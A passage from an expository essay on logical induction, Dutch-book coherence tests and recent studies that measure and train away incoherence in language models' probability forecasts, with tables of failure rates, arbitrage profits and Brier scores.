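If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not a theorem, the limit of its probability is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

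In the meantime, the reasoner may be incoherent about simple things. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which, on day 17, the reasoner has credence 0.12 in "*A* and *B*" but only 0.01 in *B*, so its credence in *A* conditional on *B* would be 1,200%. A bookmaker who sold the reasoner a bet on "*A* and *B*" for 0.12 and bought a bet on *B* from it for 0.01 would be certain to gain at least 0.11.

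*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises the theory for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The proof above rules out an estimate that covers every sentence, but not estimates for particular kinds of sentence. For example, someone might prove that a given algorithm learns a given pattern within a million days.

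The criterion itself can't supply such estimates, because a reasoner that meets it would still meet it if finitely many days' prices were changed. So no record of past credences, however long or foolish, can show that a reasoner violates the criterion. De Finetti's test, by contrast, can show that a single day's prices are incoherent. The real drawback of replacing his test with logical induction seems to be that the new standard applies to designs of reasoners and can't be used to judge anyone's credences today.

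### Is polynomial time arbitrary?

The criterion protects the reasoner only from traders that run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and his colleagues say this choice is not essential. The same construction works with a smaller class of traders, such as those whose running time grows only in proportion to *n*, although the reasoner then learns fewer patterns.

The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives a better reply. It proves that the same reasoner is safe even from exponential-time traders if we look only at its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the *n*th is day 2^(2^*n*). Such a trader might need 2^(*n*²) steps to write its *n*th order.

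| *n* | Steps the trader needs | Number of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 34 million | 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 69 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A polynomial-time trader can take at least n steps on day n, so it can do the slower trader's calculations on the selected days and do nothing on the others. If the slower trader could exploit the prices on the selected days, the polynomial-time trader could exploit the whole sequence of prices, which the criterion forbids.

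The time limit therefore depends partly on how we choose to measure time. The reasoner also learns the harder patterns, but far more slowly. This makes the cut-off less arbitrary, but it also makes the lack of a deadline for learning more serious.

### Losing only so much

The criterion may seem too lenient, because it allows losses of any size as long as they eventually stop growing. A stricter criterion would set a single cap, for example that no trader risking at most 1 may ever win more than 10.

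A single cap on every trader's gains would require much of logical omniscience, because any finite list of answers fits inside an efficient program. Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.5 that each of forty remote digits of π is even. Some trader has all forty answers written into it. It bets on one digit at a time and gains 0.50 on each, or 20 in total. The reasoner could keep all such traders under the cap only if it knew most of the answers in advance.

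Abram Demski defends a more forgiving view. Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right triangle as 119 cm and 120 cm, and has credence 0.4 that the third side is 169 cm. By Pythagoras's theorem, it is exactly 169 cm. A bookmaker who has done the calculation can pay her 0.40 for a bet that is sure to pay him 1. This could be called a Dutch book, or the bookmaker could be said to have inside information, like someone who knows a secret about a horse race. Demski suggests accepting that there is no principled distinction between the two descriptions. The agent should then learn to avoid logical mistakes in the same way she learns that the sun rises every morning. She may still accept a Dutch book, but she can lose only a limited amount before she learns better.

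On this view, a law of logic differs from a lesson of experience only in the weight the agent gives it at the start. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* works this way, with the firm's weights limiting what each trader can win. With a budget of 1, the first trader in the list can win at most 12, and the fifth at most 192.

If the first trader enforces the rule that "*A* and *B*" is never more probable than *B*, the reasoner can lose at most 12 by violating it. A designer could put the obvious rules first, which would partly satisfy Eells's wish that a rational person should see simple logical facts but may miss complicated ones. But the criterion does not require any particular order.

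A limit on losses also limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen. Suppose that, once a certain theorem has been proved, the fifth trader buys a bet on it every day the price is 0.90 or less. The trader gains at least 0.10 each time, so there can be at most 1,920 such days, but this calculation allows the last of them to be a trillion years away. A bound of 192 also doesn't protect an agent who owns only 100 from ruin. Demski's view suits someone who makes many small bets over a long life better than someone who could be ruined by one.

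### From credences to decisions

A logical inductor has credences but makes no choices, even about what to think about, so it can't determine whether Savage's agent should spend 5 dollars on computing a digit. Oesterheld and his co-authors apply a similar approach to an agent who faces one decision after another. They do not attempt to say at what odds a person should bet on one particular conjecture, and they hold that no theory could.

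In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. She also considers hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call her a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions. First, her estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must have a reason to reject it. She must keep testing it by following its advice in some rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

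Suppose a reasoner can take either a stated sum or a bet in each round, and the bet pays the value of a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1). If the sum is 0.6, then under standard decision theory she should compute the digit and take the bet if it is 1. The new theory leads to more practical advice in three steps.

1. One hypothesis recommends the stated sum and promises exactly that. It always keeps its promise, so she can reject it only finitely often, and her estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sum.
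2. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If she cannot predict the digits, her tests of it earn 0.5 on average, so her estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same goes for promises still closer to 0.5.
3. Since her estimates may not be too high on average, she has to earn that much. She can do so only by taking the sum almost always when it is above 0.5 and the bet almost always when it is below.

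An agent like this needs much less computation than the algorithm in *Logical Induction*. In Oesterheld and colleagues' design, the agent holds an auction in each round, and each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth and adds the reward received. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and under mild conditions some extra time is necessary.

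The theory also covers choices that a logically omniscient agent cannot handle consistently. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew in advance which option she would choose, the other would always pay more, so she would choose that one instead, contradicting what she knew. The bounded agent finds that the second option pays 0 whenever she takes it, and learns to take the first almost every time.

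Her protection against Dutch books is weaker than a logical inductor's. If she can always get 0.5 by declining a bookmaker's bets, her average reward will be at least 0.5 in the long run. But suppose that accepting the bets always leaves her with 0.4, while one hypothesis predicts that accepting them will give her 0.6. She can reject that hypothesis only if she keeps testing it, and she loses 0.1 on every test. If she tests it on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, by day 10,000 she has accepted the bets 100 times and lost 10, or 0.001 a day. Her total loss grows without limit even though her average loss shrinks to zero, so she does not satisfy Demski's standard. She has to keep testing because she sees only the reward of the option she takes, and an option that has always given low rewards might start to give high ones. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a stronger version of their conditions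 would also make the agent coherent in the way a logical inductor is.

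## How incoherent are language models' forecasts?

Unlike the logical induction criterion, De Finetti's test can detect incoherence in a single day's prices. Researchers now apply it to language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer questions. When people ask how likely a recession or a flood is, these models reply with a number.

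Researchers usually judge forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 for an event that happens, 0 for one that doesn't), so lower scores are better. But they can't score forecasts about the future until the outcomes are known. Testing a model on past events is quicker, but the model's training text may include the outcomes. Looking for a Dutch book avoids both problems because it requires only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events.

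A search for a Dutch book can also detect any incoherence in a set of answers. If there is no Dutch book, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that some probability distribution fits all the answers. As the economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), no further test of the same answers can then show that they break the laws of probability. Checking coherence is NP-complete in general, but researchers who write the questions themselves can keep the number of possible cases small.

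### Ten consistency checks

The method comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, two of these researchers and Lukas Fluri had found that GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to simple pairs such as a question and its negation. That work scored each kind of inconsistency differently, so the scores were hard to compare or add up. The 2024 paper used betting profit as a common unit for all of them.

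They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and used the model GPT-4o to write related questions. They then asked a model each question separately and ran ten checks on the answers. The table shows how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed five of the checks.

| Questions | What coherence requires | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
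|---|---|---|---|
| *A*; not *A* | The answers add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| *A* in two wordings | The answers are equal | 56% | 53% |
| *A*; *B*, which follows from *A* | *B* is at least as probable as *A* | 27% | 18% |
| *A*; *B* given *A*; *A* and *B* | The first times the second equals the third | 41% | 66% |
| *A*; *B*; *A* or *B*; *A* and *B* | The first two add up to the same as the last two | 65% | 57% |

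Counting failures requires deciding how large an inconsistency matters. If prices were fixed, a bookmaker could multiply his winnings by betting more, so Paleka and colleagues let the price move against him as he bets. Under their rule, a bookmaker who moves the price of a sentence from *p* to *q* earns log *q* − log *p* if the sentence is true and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) if it is false. Their arbitrage metric is the largest total profit he can guarantee. It is also the largest margin by which a coherent rival is certain to beat the model under a logarithmic penalty.

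If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to *A* and 0.6 to "not *A*", the bookmaker does best by moving the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551.

| | Earned on *A* | Earned on "not *A*" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true | −0.1065 | +0.1166 | 0.010 |
| *A* is false | +0.0962 | −0.0861 | 0.010 |

An answer set fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, so this pair only just fails. (The same pair's arbitrage profit per unit of stake is 0.05, so figures in the two units aren't comparable.) The logarithm makes the metric stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum 0.10 away from 1, but their guaranteed profit is 0.057. The stricter treatment seems right, because the first answer implies an 11% chance of "not *A*", while the second answer is only 1%.

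Their second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. It is based on an imagined forecaster who simulates the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Her answers for *A* and "not *A*" will rarely add up to exactly 1, because each comes from a different set of simulations. With answers near 0.5 and 0.6, the total has a standard deviation of 0.035, so a total of 1.10 is almost 2.9 standard deviations too high. Paleka and colleagues count anything above 2.58 standard deviations as a failure, a threshold the imagined forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time.

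They also compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores. Across all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.62 for market questions and 0.49 for news questions using the arbitrage metric. Using the frequentist metric, it was 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the models' Brier scores. The arbitrage metric was therefore only a slightly better guide to accuracy than an exam result, though the frequentist metric was clearly better.

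The correlation with accuracy varied widely between checks. By the arbitrage metric, it was 0.92 and 0.71 for the check on "*B* given *A*". For the check on negations, it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the models that did better on the check tended to be less accurate. One possible reason is that uninformative forecasts can easily pass the negation check. A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes it but fails the check on "*B* given *A*", because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

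Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o failed 49% of the checks on negations and 7% of those on consequences. These results were available more than three years before Brier scores for the same forecasts could be calculated.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Each of those checks covers at most four answers. Small groups of answers can be coherent even when the whole set is not, as with the gambler who has credence 0.5 in each of three horses winning. Andrews and Sarkar therefore test all of a model's answers about a stock together.

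The researchers picked 50 trading days at random between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The model had to forecast the next day's return on the same scale, which they divided into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined in 16 ways. Excluding the combination with no ranges, which can't happen, and the one with all four, which must happen, leaves 14 events. The researchers asked each question in a new session without access to the other questions or answers.

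A linear program then finds the best book. Linear programs maximize a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the bookmaker's 14 stakes, and his profit in each of the four ranges is a weighted sum of them. The program makes the lowest of the four profits as high as possible while the stakes add up to no more than 1. The calculation is easy because there are only four cases.

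In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for one from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for one from −1 to 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a bookmaker can buy a bet that pays 1/3 on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611, and sell a bet that pays 1/3 on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, he collects 1/3 and pays out 1/3. If it falls outside both, none of the bets pays, so he keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

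Most sets of answers from GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar study most closely, were less exploitable than this. The mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit of stake, and the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. Random variation doesn't explain the rest, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

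GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.199. Since the arbitrage profit is also the distance from coherence, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's answers on an average stock-day would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent, compared with 0.2 for GPT-OSS-120B.

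The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, ranking the models by coherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical rankings). The accuracy figures are less reliable than the coherence figures because some models' training data included text written after the forecast dates, which may have contained information about the outcomes.

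### Linked events and stray remarks

Profits rose when the questions linked two stocks or two days. For two stocks, Andrews and Sarkar added 16 events such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest". This raised the mean profit by 0.0024, but adding events can never lower the profit, so the rise might have come just from asking more questions.

A second experiment kept the number of events at eight. Four were the ranges for stock A, and the other four each combined a range for A with a range for stock B. In the linked version, the four combinations covered every way A could fall in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other version, each combination used a different range for A, so no such sum applied. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked events, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days instead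 of two stocks.

Remarks that have nothing to do with the stock also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The researchers added a note to each question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the seven notes raised the profit significantly, and the worst raised it about tenfold. In one of the two most harmful notes, the user expressed optimism. In the other, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

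A number like 70% can make forecasts incoherent by moving every answer towards it. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 0.40 for an event and 0.60 for its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which gives a bookmaker a profit of 0.04 on bets that pay 1. The battery remark tests this cleanly because it has no bearing on any of the events. The gut feeling is harder to interpret. In one session the person feels that the event has a 70% chance, and in another that its complement does. A model that gave the gut feeling some weight would be answering the two questions on different evidence, and coherence doesn't require such answers to sum to 1.

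Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but giving it a recent headline about the company made them much less coherent.

The same test works for forecasts that nobody can check for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day's return.

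### Separate chats and single conversations

Tests on political and economic questions have found larger inconsistencies. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October 2026, reports results for three models on 30 groups of questions: ten pairs that describe one event in different words, ten pairs of an event and its complement, and ten series of six thresholds, where each event includes the next. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half the groups were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and question type. These are answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the arbitrage profit for each pair.

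| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% | 0.10 |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% | 0.115 |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

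The failure rates are harder to interpret than these examples. *From Prompts to Posteriors* counts any inconsistency, however small, and the models ran at a setting that makes answers vary, so a model could fail just because its answers to two equivalent questions varied. A series of six thresholds contains 15 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order is enough to fail it. Some pairs of questions treated as equivalent are not. One model gave a 70% probability that courts would "block" some restrictions on postal voting and a 60% probability that they would "strike down" those restrictions. This counts as a failure, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

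When the models answered a whole group of questions in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for a second model, Gemma 4. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B, the only model they tried this with. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit, and asking all 14 questions together reduced it to about the level of rounding error.

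A model that sees all the questions together can use simple arithmetic to make its answers add up. If it has just answered 0.35 for a blockade, it can subtract this from 1 and answer 0.65 for no blockade, even if 0.35 was a poor estimate. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) argues that showing a model all the candidate answers together therefore makes it impossible to gauge the coherence of its confidence. The joint test still shows that GPT-OSS-120B can apply the laws of probability to these 14 events when it sees them together.

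Models with web access still make incoherent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a news search on questions from May to July 2026. The forecasts for an event and its complement should sum to 1, but the squared difference between their sum and 1 averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points. The system searched separately for each question, so some of the gap may come from finding different articles.

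### One agent or fourteen?

A Dutch book shows that an agent is inconsistent only if that agent posted all the prices. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because there is no reason to expect different roles to give the same probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar follow this advice, but each answer still comes from a separate session with no access to the others. No single session is at fault by Hacking's equal-knowledge standard, because the bookmaker has seen 14 prices and each session has access only to its own.

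The sessions also resemble the rows of Elga and Rayo's access table, each of which is coherent only by itself. But the comparison doesn't help a user who asks on Monday how likely a flood is, asks on Tuesday how likely it is that there will be no flood, and then makes plans using both answers. If the two probabilities don't add up to 1, at least one is wrong. Whether or not the model has beliefs, the test measures how far users can rely on its separate answers to fit together.

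Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) explain in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a failed test shows a model's beliefs are incoherent only if we assume that the numbers it gives accurately reflect those beliefs. They compared different ways of getting a number from one model. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer. Another is to ask it the question 16 times and count how often it gives the same answer.

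One test used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so the model should be at least as confident in its answer when told who the director is. The model's stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, while confidence estimated from its repeated answers broke it on 31%.

The stated probabilities did better only because nearly all were close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for one to exceed another. On a different set of questions, the probabilities the model stated for rival answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average, though at most one answer could be right. How coherent the model appears therefore depends on the test and on how its probabilities are obtained.

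### Coherent without being informative

A dogmatic model could be perfectly coherent and still forecast stock returns badly. If a model were always certain that the next return would fall between −1 and 0, its forecasts would allow no arbitrage profit. On days when it was wrong, its forecasts for 8 of the 14 events would be completely wrong, giving a Brier score of 0.57. If it were right 40% of the time, its average score would be 0.34, far worse than that of any model in the study.

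A cautious forecaster who gave each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4 every day would be just as uninformative. Their profit would also be 0, and their Brier score would be 0.214 whatever happened, slightly better than that of the least accurate of the 15 models. The next day's return is very hard to predict, which helps to explain why the models' Brier scores were so close together.

Another reason is that the penalty is squared. If a model's arbitrage profit is 0.2, any coherent set of answers differs from the model's by at least 0.2 on at least one event, so correcting the answers must reduce the total squared error by at least 0.04. Over 14 events, this guarantees an improvement of only about 0.003 in the Brier score, though the actual improvement may be larger. The close match between coherence and accuracy in these 15 models therefore need not hold for a model built to score well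 on coherence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models revise their predictions, similarly calls incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", because the harm it does depends mainly on how accurate the model is.

These tests also avoid most of the dispute about logical omniscience. The researchers built the relations between the events into the questions, and a table with four rows is enough to check all 14 events about a stock. In the terms used earlier, the scores measure relative coherence at a very low level of logical knowledge. They don't test knowledge of deep theorems, so a model that gave 0.1 to each possible value of Savage's remote digit of π would pass. But the usual excuse for incoherence, that nobody could have been expected to find the proof, doesn't apply to the stock forecasts, and GPT-OSS-120B gets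 the sums right when it sees all 14 questions together.

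## Does betting against a language model improve its probabilities?

For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens, so a Dutch book against a language model suggests a way to correct the model's probabilities. Researchers have tried this either by adjusting the model's answers afterwards or by training the model so that a bookmaker can gain less from its answers.

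### Correcting answers afterwards

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes related questions and asks a language model all of them. It then calculates how a bookmaker would move the prices to guarantee himself the most profit, and returns the new price for the original question.

Suppose a model answers 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a rewording of it. The bookmaker does best by moving both prices to 0.555, which guarantees him 0.095. To find this price, the program converts the answers to odds (0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67), multiplies them, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability. For a question and its negation, it does the same with the first answer and 1 minus the second.

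The corrected forecasts can still be incoherent, because the program writes new related questions for each question it receives. If a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of that rewording, the program corrects the 0.5 to about 0.55 and the 0.6 to about 0.65. Running the program again on its own corrected answers reduces the gap but takes many more model calls. One round with all ten of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks takes 49 calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. They estimated that, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, the cost per question would be about 2 cents for one round and about 2,500 dollars for four.

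They therefore tried only a few checks. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles. In each round, the "weighted average" correction picks a new event *B* and recalculates the probability of *A* from the model's answers about *B*, *A* given *B*, and *A* given not-*B*.

| Correction, after four rounds | Failures on negation | Failures on "*B* given *A*" | Mean profit, all ten checks | Brier score |
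|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 44% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 6% | 98% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Weighted average | 53% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation failures, but it made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. Fixing one inconsistency can create another. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to *A*, 0.7 to "not *A*", 0.2 to "*A* and *B*", and 0.4 to the negation of "*A* and *B*". The program leaves *A* at 0.3 but raises "*A* and *B*" to 0.38, which makes the conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

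The loss of accuracy is consistent with the theorem that a coherent rival always does better, because the theorem is about the total penalty for all the answers and the program returns only one of them. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote, and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answers are both 0.45. If the right probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared distance from them falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first answer moves from the correct value of 0.40 to 0.45.

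When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, the Brier score on the original questions improved by 2.8%. Averaging ten separate answers to each question improved it by 6.6%. This suggests the table's gains from rewording may come mostly from averaging out noise. Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a list of the logical relations between the questions and asked it to reconcile its own forecasts. The reconciled forecasts were perfectly coherent, but their Brier score was 4.0% worse than before.

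### Profit as a training penalty

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce some measure of how bad its answers are. In August 2026 Andrews proposed including the arbitrage profit in that measure. Like the tests of models' forecasts, this doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The profit also changes continuously with the answers, so training can reward small improvements. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and penalising any disagreement between the answers. A second model could look for problems that the first handles badly.

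The proposal did not include experiments. Andrews says the penalty should not be the only goal of training, because a model can avoid it with any coherent probabilities, however inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues had similarly warned that a model might learn to pass consistency checks without forecasting any better.

### A first measurement below the threshold

Dragonevskiy published the first experiments with this kind of penalty in September 2026. The single-author study tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on sentences made from templates.

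He began by measuring how incoherent four such models were before any further training. He gave them 600 small groups of related statements, some about real capitals, rivers and mountains and others about invented things, in three formats: Russian yes-or-no questions, English true-or-false questions and Russian numbered choices. He had decided in advance to drop the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, which met that condition.

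He accepted this verdict on the measure he had chosen, but a closer look at the results revealed large errors that didn't show up in the median. On negations in the Russian yes-or-no format, a bookmaker's median profit from the smallest model was 0.472. The maximum is 0.5, when a model is certain that a statement and its negation are both true, or that both are false. The models also gave the same statement different probabilities in different formats. By betting on one format against another, a bookmaker could make a mean profit of 0.151 per unit of stake from the smallest model and 0.064 from the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but the bookmaker's median profit from it was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers.

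### Authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that a model would give the same claim different probabilities depending on how it is phrased. Suppose half of its training text is by Ann, who asserts a claim, and half is by Ben, who denies it. Ann writes formally 80% of the time and Ben 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal contexts, where Ann is usually the author, and 0.2 in informal ones. A bookmaker can sell the model a bet on the claim for 0.80 in a formal conversation and buy the same bet from it for 0.20 in an informal one. The payouts cancel, so he keeps 0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

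More training text would not help, because these are the correct probabilities for predicting what Ann and Ben will write. Dragonevskiy grants that the model is reasoning well in treating style as evidence about the author, but he argues that a user's choice of phrasing is not evidence about the claim. Training on text prediction never compares the answers to one question in two phrasings, so he concludes that some other part of training must make that comparison.

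The argument shows that perfect text prediction can produce this kind of incoherence, but not how much of the incoherence in real models arises this way. All the models he tested had been further trained to follow instructions, and he noticed the pattern only after his planned measurement failed.

### Training against the bookmaker

In his first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions correctly. For one version, he added a penalty equal to the bookmaker's best profit from bets on a statement and its negation and from bets on the same statement in two formats. He trained each version four times with different random starting points.

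The penalty worked very well on negations. On statements that were not in the training data, the bookmaker's median profit was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the version trained only on facts. The median profit was 0.237 before any of this training, so learning facts had made the model less coherent. But half of the runs with the penalty collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that in some of these the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5, while in others its answers were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. The bookmaker can't profit in either case. In the collapsed runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required combining two comparisons.

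Factual training alone did not prevent this, apparently because nothing penalized wrong probabilities for the statements in the bets. In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy therefore added a squared-error penalty for each of those statements known to be true or false. He left out statements about invented things, for which 0.5 is a reasonable answer. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for the version trained only on facts. Factual accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for that version. One run clearly deteriorated, and another narrowly missed his standard for stability.

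He had also reduced the weight of the profit penalty and started keeping the best version saved during each run, so the comparison with the first experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy penalty. However, four runs with the profit penalty at its original weight did not collapse either, which suggests that the lower weight was not what prevented collapse.

A later experiment left out the profit penalty to see how much the accuracy penalty did by itself.

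| Training | Profit on negations (median) | Profit between formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and profit penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy penalty explains part of the improvement on negations. It pushes the probability of a true statement towards 1 and that of its negation towards 0, so the two come closer to adding up to 1. It did not reduce disagreements between formats, and all the improvement there came from the profit penalty.

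Unlike the gains from ArbitrageForecaster, these gains carried over to at least one check outside the training. Training used only bets with two prices, but in all ten runs the model also became more coherent about groups of three statements, such as "*A* is taller than *B*", "*B* is taller than *C*" and "*A* is taller than *C*". Dragonevskiy had predicted that training on small books would not carry over to larger ones. The mean profit on these groups was only 0.0036 before training, so there was little incoherence to remove. It fell to 0.0015 after training with bets, but rose to 0.020 after factual training alone.

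The method also worked on a second model, Phi-3.5, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy tested it on a Russian phrase for "it is false that" that had not appeared in training. The penalties reduced the median profit for this phrase from 0.126 to 0.005. For the phrase used in training, the median profit was almost exactly 0, so the model had learned partly about negation in general and partly about that particular wording.

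### Weaker results at 7 billion parameters

With the same settings, the results for a model with 7 billion parameters were less reliable. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0, but the profit between formats only halved, from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target reduction. One of the four runs collapsed, with a factual accuracy of 51%. He then tried a smaller profit penalty and, separately, a larger accuracy penalty, with two runs each. None of these four runs collapsed. This suggests the method needs adjusting for each size of model, but four runs are too few to be sure.

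Low incoherence is also harder to interpret in this model. Even before the training, nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1, and such extreme answers can be coherent whether they are right or wrong. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent gain in coherence from the smallest to the largest model in this family was really a gain in confidence.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Training on outcomes can make a model more coherent even without a penalty for incoherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, rewarding correct answers and well-judged probabilities. The model's forecasts became more accurate, and its forecasts on long-range questions also became more consistent.

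Yuan and colleagues tested the separate effects of the two goals on a larger scale. They trained a model with 35 billion parameters to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, the model received the forecasts and reasoning for a group of about seven related questions. The training penalised squared error where the outcome was known, incoherence within the group, and distance from the original forecasts, in roughly equal parts. They then removed one component at a time. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts on 1,587 test questions.

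| Version | Brier score | Errors in probabilities that should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts for the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

The penalty for incoherence made the forecasts much more coherent but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on access to the reasoning, and the model did almost as well when it saw no related questions. Together with the collapsed runs in Dragonevskiy's experiment, this suggests that training can make a model coherent, but that its probabilities won't be useful unless something else also pushes them towards the truth.
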